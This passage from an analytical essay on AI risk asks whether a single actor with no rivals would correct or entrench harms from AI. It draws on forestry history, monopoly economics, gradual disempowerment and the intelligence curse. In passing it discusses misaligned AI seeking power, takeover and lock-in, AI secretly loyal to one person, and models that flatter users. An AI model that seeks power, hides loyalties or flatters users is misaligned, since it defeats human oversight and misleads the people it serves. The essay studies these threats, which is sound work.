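The commenter also thought dependency was harmless by itself, because even if society couldn't give up AI, it would only need to be able to repair it. Clarke's electricity example and the difficulty of banning social media are both about giving something up. The commenter thought the better comparison was improving social media after its release. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximized clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback.

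Christiano largely agreed. He thought the problem would become permanent mainly through misaligned systems seeking power. Without such systems, he expected a missed opportunity, in which AI would help little with matters such as improving government, where good feedback comes slowly. He compared this to the failures of the education system.

The YouTube example shows that a company can change a widely used system when nothing inside the system resists. It also shows that a successful repair may achieve little, because human feedback is another proxy. When OpenAI gave more weight to its users' ratings, the resulting model flattered them. YouTube had competitors when it made its change, so the example does not show whether a company without competitors would have done the same.

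If the objection is right, a single actor without power-seeking AI could make the same mistakes for a century and still recover. Its citizens would lose a great deal in the meantime, and those who died before the repair would never regain what they had lost, but the loss would not be a catastrophe in Clarke's sense. With power-seeking AI, recovery would depend on how long the actor could keep the systems in check.

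Christiano partly answered this question when a reader urged him to say plainly that his scenario ends with robot armies that even a united humanity could not defeat. He expected failure to come sooner, because there are easier ways to lose control than losing a war. He also worried that mentioning a united humanity would make unity look like a solution, when he considered it only a "stopgap".

As a stopgap, unity helps only if it delays lock-in until the repair is ready. As a rough illustration, suppose a united humanity is eight times as hard to overcome as a divided one, and the ability of AI systems to overcome it doubles every year. Unity then delays lock-in by three years, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. In the table above, rivals brought lock-in forward to year 5, and the repair was ready in year 7. Unity would move lock-in back to year 8, a year after the repair was ready. But if the systems'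 ability doubled every four months, unity would delay lock-in by only one year, to year 6, and the repair would still be a year late.

### Why the damage may take a century to show

The table is based on the assumption that a single actor would take longer to notice harm, and state planning provides some evidence that this can take an extremely long time. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott describes how officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests scientifically in the late eighteenth century. They measured each forest only by the volume of timber it could yield each year, then remade the forests to fit this measure by clearing the undergrowth and planting straight rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce.

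For a long time, timber yields and profits rose, and the end of a wood shortage seemed to prove the method right. The peasants knew at once that something had gone wrong, because they lost grazing, firewood, food and medicines, but none of these appeared in the accounts. One crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, and the first had grown well partly by using up soil that the old mixed forest had built over centuries. The decline took about a century to become obvious, after foresters had planted the second crop. Timber production, the only thing they had been trying to increase, fell by 20% to 30%.

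The repair was also slow. Foresters put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after ant colonies that foresters had raised and brought in. Meanwhile, foresters kept planting a single species for timber, the practice that had caused the damage. Growing a mixed forest again would have taken another human lifetime.

Competition between states did not expose the mistake. France, Britain and the United States copied the German forestry method while its first crop was still doing well, and by the end of the nineteenth century it was standard across the world. Comparison with a neighbour helps only if the neighbour is doing something different and the harm appears soon enough for their results to differ. In 1850, a single ruler of the whole world would have seen much the same healthy rows of spruce as the rulers of a dozen competing countries.

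Most badly planned forests did not lead to famine, and Scott set out to explain why some state plans, such as the Great Leap Forward and Soviet collectivization, became human disasters. He argues that a full disaster needs four things together:

1. Officials simplify nature and society until they can count and control them.
2. The planners have an uncritical faith in science and rational design, which he calls high modernism.
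3. An authoritarian state is able and willing to force the plans on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Scott does not list foreign rivals, but they may still contribute, because he thinks governments most easily seize emergency powers, and citizens are least able to object, during war, revolution or economic collapse. A world government would have no foreign wars. But lacking rivals would not make its planners more modest, and people who opposed a plan could not get help from abroad.

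According to Scott, high modernism did much less harm in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, and could even lead to useful reform. On his account, then, correction comes mainly from people inside the country who can refuse a plan. A world republic with free newspapers and strong unions might correct its mistakes faster than a small dictatorship surrounded by enemies.

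AI may weaken this protection even in a free country. Scott points out that workers can nearly halt a factory by following its rules exactly, since every workplace depends on unwritten habits and improvisations. People who improvise also find out where the rules are wrong. If a government replaced them with AI systems that constantly work to raise its figures, it might increase production, but it would lose many of the people who would have told it that the figures were misleading.

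Scott thinks large companies simplify the world as drastically as states do, except that a company's simplifications have to be profitable. In the German forests, the state and the timber merchants wanted the same thing. Scott also thinks the state sometimes defends local variety, so he does not see leaving everything to the market as the remedy.

### Slack that goes to waste

The case for correction assumes that a single actor would use its slack to look for faults. The economist Robin Hanson gives reasons to doubt this in *Will World Government Rot?*. As the threat of outside competition weakens, he expects politicians in a large government to put more effort into fighting each other and into rent seeking, which means using political influence to gain wealth that others have produced. Governments also become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. A government that faces no outside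 threat can fund an honest audit, but it can also survive without one.

Hanson also worries about what he calls rot. As programmers keep adding features to a large program, its parts come to depend on each other, until every change is difficult. They can tidy it up for a while, but they almost always end up replacing it with a new one. Hanson sees a similar pattern in legal codes and in empires, which rise and then fall, and he notes that industries with many firms keep innovating much more than industries with very few.

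If global government is like old software, its repairs would take longer every decade, so $F$ would grow. Replacing it would be much harder than replacing a program, because no other government would be running in the meantime. But Hanson's comparisons only suggest this. He leaves open whether global government resembles an ageing organism or an open market, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. His evidence about companies is mixed, since older firms grow more slowly but do not seem to die at a higher rate.

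In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson applies a similar argument to culture. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures under constant pressure from war, famine and disease. Neighbours quickly replaced any culture that drifted into habits that did not work. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single dominant culture of the world's elites, and peace and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die. He thinks harmful habits can now spread everywhere and stay, and that falling birth rates are the most plausible case.

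He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, until small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish take over. Such groups have been doubling about every twenty years. A group that kept this up for three centuries would become about 33,000 times larger. Few trends last that long, but he compares their growth to that of Christianity in the Roman Empire.

Hanson's argument has a serious difficulty when applied to unmeasured values. He calls a habit adaptive if the people who have it survive and spread, and a culture can spread by being cruel. Alexander feared this kind of competition in "Meditations on Moloch". Hanson replies that a culture that dies out cannot achieve any of its other goals either. That is true, but a single actor might keep its culture alive without exposing it to famine and war, and Hanson admits that bringing those pressures back would do severe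 harm.

His most relevant warning is about a world government that works well. For years he took some comfort in thinking that present forms of government are too clumsy to run a whole world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he considers futarchy, his proposal for having people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He had hoped a world futarchy with the right long-term goal might prevent civilization from collapsing.

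He later realized that he had missed the most worrying case, a government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, and its people might live comfortably while their numbers shrank towards extinction. It would be a single actor that worked as designed but pursued a bad proxy. Its citizens would probably report that they were satisfied, so it would have little reason to look further.

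### A single point of failure

*Solipsistic Superintelligence* considers the opposing view that one well-aligned AI system would be safer and easier to oversee than many systems, which can race each other, collude or reach deadlock. It argues that this comparison is unfair because the single system would still have to work among people and institutions that change their behaviour in response to it, and its designers would not have prepared it for them. It adds that the internet, immune systems and ecosystems are all more resilient because they have many parts.

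A reader of Christiano's 2019 essay imagined how having several powers might help humanity survive. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI. A world with only one government would have no other state that could keep control if that government lost it.

Whether several powers are safer than one depends on what one failure does to everyone else. Suppose each power has a 20% chance of failing to correct its AI in time, independently of the others. With a single actor, the chance of disaster is 20%. With three powers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 49%. If one surviving power is enough to preserve what people value, three powers are much safer than one. If one failure ruins everybody, for example through an uncontrollable war, three are more than twice as dangerous.

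However, the failures would not be fully independent. Three companies that train their systems on similar users' ratings will tend to produce systems that fail in similar ways, as the copied German forests did. The more alike the powers are, the more they behave like a single actor, and the less protection having several provides.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence* argues that competition leads to cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with identifiable partners and enough time to punish bad behaviour before the damage builds up. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't tell what harm a technology will do until it is too entrenched to change easily. AI developers can change a system in days, while skills, laws and customs take months or years to adjust.

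A single actor has no rivals to compare itself with, but it could recover some of that comparison internally. The state formed from the fifty cities could leave five of them on the old methods of policing and pay an independent office to survey residents in all fifty. If the old methods cost 20% more, the whole policing bill would rise by 2%. A city competing for employers would struggle to justify even that, but a state with money to spare could pay it indefinitely. Protecting the five cities from the officials who run the other forty-five would be harder, because good results in the five would be evidence against those officials.

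## Whose values a single actor would serve

Officials who buried good results from the five comparison cities would do so knowingly, to keep their jobs. They would have the survey of what residents wanted, and no rival would be forcing them to ignore it. Neither poor measurement nor competition explains this case, because both explanations assume that whoever runs the AI would regret the damage. The police chiefs wanted real safety, and the fish farmers wanted a clean lake. But an actor may own an obedient AI system and use it for purposes that other people do not share.

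### The customer who sets the quality

An ordinary monopoly is a mild example. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, studied a monopoly that chooses both the price and quality of its product. Such a company considers what an improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one who would stop buying if the price rose slightly, because that person limits what it can charge everyone. It has no reason to consider what the improvement is worth to its average customer.

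Suppose a sole developer sells a chatbot at one monthly price. Fifty heavy users would pay up to $30 and fifty casual users up to $20. Running the basic chatbot costs almost nothing, so the developer earns most by charging $20 and keeping all hundred. It is considering two changes, each costing $2 a month per user. One makes the chatbot check its answers, which is worth $6 to a heavy user and $1 to a casual one. The other makes the chatbot more flattering, which is worth $3 to a casual user, but a heavy user would pay $2 to avoid it.

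| Version | Best single price | Monthly profit | Total value to users, minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Careful | $21 | $1,900 | $2,650 |
| Flattering | $23 | $2,100 | $2,350 |

The developer ranks the versions in the reverse order of their total value. The flattering version wins because what casual users will pay determines the price. The heavy users dislike it but still pay, since the chatbot is worth $28 to them and costs $23. The developer has measured everyone's wishes correctly, and an AI system that set the chatbot's price and features would be serving the developer perfectly.

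The result depends on selling one version to everyone. If the developer could sell the basic chatbot for $20 and the careful one for $26, it would earn $2,200, more than from the flattering version alone. Selling separate versions doesn't work for qualities that all users share, such as a chatbot's effect on public debate. A rival would also help, because it could offer the careful version for $22 and take every heavy user, so in this case the damage comes from the absence of competition.

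An honest regulator would still struggle to correct the company's choice of quality. According to Spence, the regulator needs to know how much customers value quality on average, which prices do not show. A subscriber who pays $20 reveals only that the chatbot is worth at least $20 to him. Spence suggests that rate-of-return regulation may be attractive in such markets. It limits a company's profit to a percentage of the capital it invests, so the company gains by investing more.

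### When the actor no longer needs people

A monopoly has no competitors but still needs customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when nobody powerful needs ordinary people for anything. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because employers have to pay the workers they depend on and governments have to keep their soldiers loyal. The effect of this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

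A simple calculation shows how this can happen with no change in anyone's aims. Suppose a government funds schools if

$$R + wB > C$$

where $R$ is the extra tax revenue that schooling brings in, $B$ is the benefit to the pupils, $C$ is the cost and $w$ is the weight the government gives to its citizens' welfare. Let the cost be 10 and the benefit to pupils 40. When people do the work, schooling raises revenue by 25, and even a government that cares nothing for its citizens will pay for it. When AI does the work, schooling raises revenue by only 2. The government will now pay only if $w$ is above 0.2, meaning that it counts a dollar of benefit to a citizen as more than 20 cents to itself. A ruler with a $w$ of 0.1 would open schools in the first case and close them in the second.

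No rival appears in this inequality. Rivals matter because they can change its terms, and they can do so in either direction.

### The economy without rival companies

Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign of how closely production is tied to human wants and work. People have money to spend mainly because someone needs their labour. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first, which would look reassuring, but then collapse before machines can do every task.

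Competitive pressure, which drives Critch's Production Web, is the most prominent of several reasons given for companies to adopt AI. But AI is also attractive to a company without rivals. AI can be copied for the cost of computing power, works without rest, and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Students who expect machines to do a job will stop training for it, and employers will stop teaching it. A monopoly can afford to keep its human staff, but it would do so only if it wanted to.

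Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In one, people grow richer through share ownership or a basic income while their say over the economy shrinks. In the other, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. The second result requires several bidders. If one body owned all the AI, it would decide without an auction whether a valley held farms or data centres. People would keep the farms only if the owner cared whether they ate or if it still needed something from them.

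### The state without rival states

Governments depend on people for taxes, security and the administration of law. Kulveit and colleagues see two protections in having human soldiers and police officers. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers and officers come from, because they might overthrow the government or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both protections and might detect a protest before it began.

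A world government would not automate out of fear of foreign states, but it would still have two other reasons to do so. AI officials would be cheaper and more consistent than human ones. They would also be easier to control, since an AI system that obeys does not take bribes, build a personal following or object on grounds of conscience. In this argument, the danger comes from obedience, so making the systems more faithful to the government would increase the danger.

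Foreign rivalry has also done citizens some good. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight. In the inequality above, a foreign threat raises $R$. A world government would lack this reason to benefit its citizens even without AI. But Kulveit and colleagues also cite work by MacInnes and others in which competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, including harsh and unequal forms of rule. Removing rivals could therefore leave citizens better or worse off, depending on which effect had been stronger.

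### Culture without rival communities

Kulveit and colleagues treat customs, beliefs and works of art as things that spread from person to person, sometimes because they help people and sometimes because they exploit human weaknesses. The harmful ones have been limited because communities with ruinous customs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and because every ideology needed living people to spread it.

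Hanson's worry about cultural drift applies to a single world culture, which would have no neighbouring cultures to protect it. AI threatens the other limit on drift, culture's dependence on people, because machines can now write, distribute and respond to culture themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in an unrelated model from another company. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

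People would adopt much of this culture without any pressure from rivals. An AI companion offers patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else. A world government could restrict such products without falling behind a rival state. But its officials would then decide what citizens may read and hear, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this power could itself weaken democratic control.

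| | What depends on rivals | What would remain without them | How rivalry has protected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Companies that keep human oversight lose business | AI costs less than human staff | Customers and workers can go elsewhere |
| **State** | Governments fear falling behind militarily | AI officials are cheaper and more obedient | Rulers needed educated workers and willing soldiers |
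| **Culture** | Creators who avoid AI lose their audience | People enjoy what AI offers them | Communities with ruinous customs lost ground |

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because each system could meet its own specification while society drifted away from what people want. They also doubt that one country could protect itself alone. If some states gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens in control, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least control. They therefore call for international coordination, as well as mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent individual people. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible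 plan for stopping the process.

Kulveit and colleagues' own account shows why coordination would not be enough. A world government could impose all these measures without losing ground to a competitor, but it would also have the least need to. Suppose it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Citizens whose taxes once supported the state would now depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, because people would be trusting the government to provide the income that employers once paid because they needed workers.

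### Would anyone keep control?

The most direct reply, the online post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of the mechanism but disputes who would lose. It estimates that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

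Other critics argued in online discussion that shareholders, directors and ministers with faithful AI advisers would ask whether a change threatened their own position, and would reject any arrangement that left nobody in charge. They could do this without coordinating. One defender of the paper replied with a hypothetical contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, provided that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would win, but that its people would no longer be in power.

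This answer works only if there are two teams. A single actor could keep team B's condition indefinitely because there would be no team A to punish it. So the scenario in which every human loses power seems to require either rivals or AI that seeks power for itself. However, the critics' case is reassuring only for people who already hold power. It offers little reassurance to the residents of a state whose rulers keep control and no longer need them.

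Defenders of the paper offered another possibility, in which AI systems no longer serve any person in an institution, only the institution itself. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. A critic objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. If that history is a guide, rulers would notice and fight back. If a government's officials had become rubber stamps without wanting to, the AI would be following the institution's rules as a proxy for what those officials cared about, which would be an ordinary case of a bad objective.

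Citizens might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Both include feedback that worsens the damage but omit feedback that might restrain it. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could set off a political conflict years before the systems were powerful enough to suppress it. He uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, and they can't show who would win such a conflict.

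Another reply relies on elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for AI agents, the A-corp, and considers the objection that such entities might come to control much of the economy. It answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep the vote but gradually lose the ability to contest what AI systems decide. Each time officials bypass human judgment, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision. This could happen without a foreign rival, though the claim is so far theoretical.

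*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter test of when such a loss would be permanent. People must lose their influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, a world republic that delegates almost everything to AI has not disempowered its citizens as long as they can still change its objectives and its rulers. People ruled by a dictator with an obedient automated army meet both conditions, even though every system he owns may be working as intended.

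### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether the powerful stay in power. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens, since better schools would not produce more oil. They argue that AI would have the same effect on a larger scale, because producing oil still takes some workers and the oil eventually runs out.

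However, countries with oil have fared very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. One man had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the wealth. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in Oman's child mortality.

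Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan had reason to fear revolt, so he provided public services to win support. He was not a single actor as this reference defines the term, because he had rivals who might have displaced him. If Eibl and Hertog are right, removing those rivals would have removed his reason for building clinics. Drago and Laine think AI would make such bargains rarer, since a government with AI surveillance and armed drones could defeat a revolt without making concessions.

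Norway is the more hopeful example. It has saved more than $300,000 per person from oil, and its citizens share the benefits. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. This suggests that how a single actor treats people depends heavily on the institutions it has when it stops needing those people.

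The comparison with the resource curse has weaknesses. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* did not believe the standard account of the curse, and others might add that war, corruption and colonial history also explain why many oil states are poor. The same reader thought that an AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous for other reasons. Drago and Laine see rivalry as part of the problem, since a state that taxed AI to pay its people an income could fall behind other states. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could afford to be as generous as Norway, but it would also face less danger than Equatorial Guinea's president if it were not.

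### One AI project or several

The same trade-off appears in the debate over whether Western governments should combine their AI efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares one project with several. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still race and regulation could slow separate companies. Some competition also improves safety, as when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

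Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China and therefore more time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a government that had justified the pooling by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought is more confident that one project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would lose the strong incentive to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, and would probably work more closely with the American government. It could also more easily build AI that is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. Such a system might be perfectly intent-aligned with the person who planted the loyalty.

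Careful design could reduce these dangers. In one version, the central project would only do basic training and safety testing, and would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Forethought objects that such rules would be a matter of policy and not of "competitive survival". A project with no rivals could repeal them without the loss of customers that a company faces when it stops selling good products. The writers' best guess is that combining the projects would be harmful on balance, though they are very uncertain. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

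A later Forethought collection, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), considers an AGI project run jointly by several governments. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research. One of the papers, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty, and its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. Joint control would bring back some rivalry inside the project, because each government would have reason to watch the others. This arrangement would protect people less well if none of the governments still needed their citizens.

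### Sorting the outcomes by cause

If people lose something they value while AI systems run an institution, one way to find the cause is to ask whether whoever is in charge would stop the damage if they saw it.

| Cause | Would the people in charge want to stop it? | What happens when their rivals disappear |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong objective** | Yes, once they understood it | The damage continues until they find a better objective |
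| **Rivalry** | Yes, but stopping alone would ruin them | They can stop |
| **The actor's own aims** | No | The damage continues and may grow |

The developer that sells the flattering chatbot and the ruler who closes the schools belong in the last row. Their systems act as intended, so better training would not help, and nobody is forcing them to make these choices, so a treaty would not help either.

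Some writers would still call this misalignment, because the outcome is bad for most people. Kulveit and colleagues use the word broadly enough to describe a whole economy or state. In that sense all three causes are misalignment, so the word no longer helps anyone decide whether to improve the AI or restrain its owner. One could also see a coordination failure among the citizens in the last row. Each might gain if all of them protested together, but anyone who protested alone would go to prison. The test removes only the ruler's rivals, so it doesn't change the citizens' problem.

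Existing categories of AI risk can miss harms caused by a single actor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving several agents. In its example, capable AI displaces human workers, who then lose their autonomy. A single owner could deliberately cause the same sequence.

Damage that remains after rivals are removed is therefore not enough to show that the objective is at fault, because the test assumed that the merged state kept the mayors' aims. A similar assumption lies behind the loss of 0 that the invented scale gives to an actor with neither rivals nor bad objectives. If that actor is a ruler who does not want what everyone else wants, the loss might be 40. Better intent alignment could raise it further, because some of the ruler's orders had previously failed when a system misread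 them or a police officer refused to carry them out.
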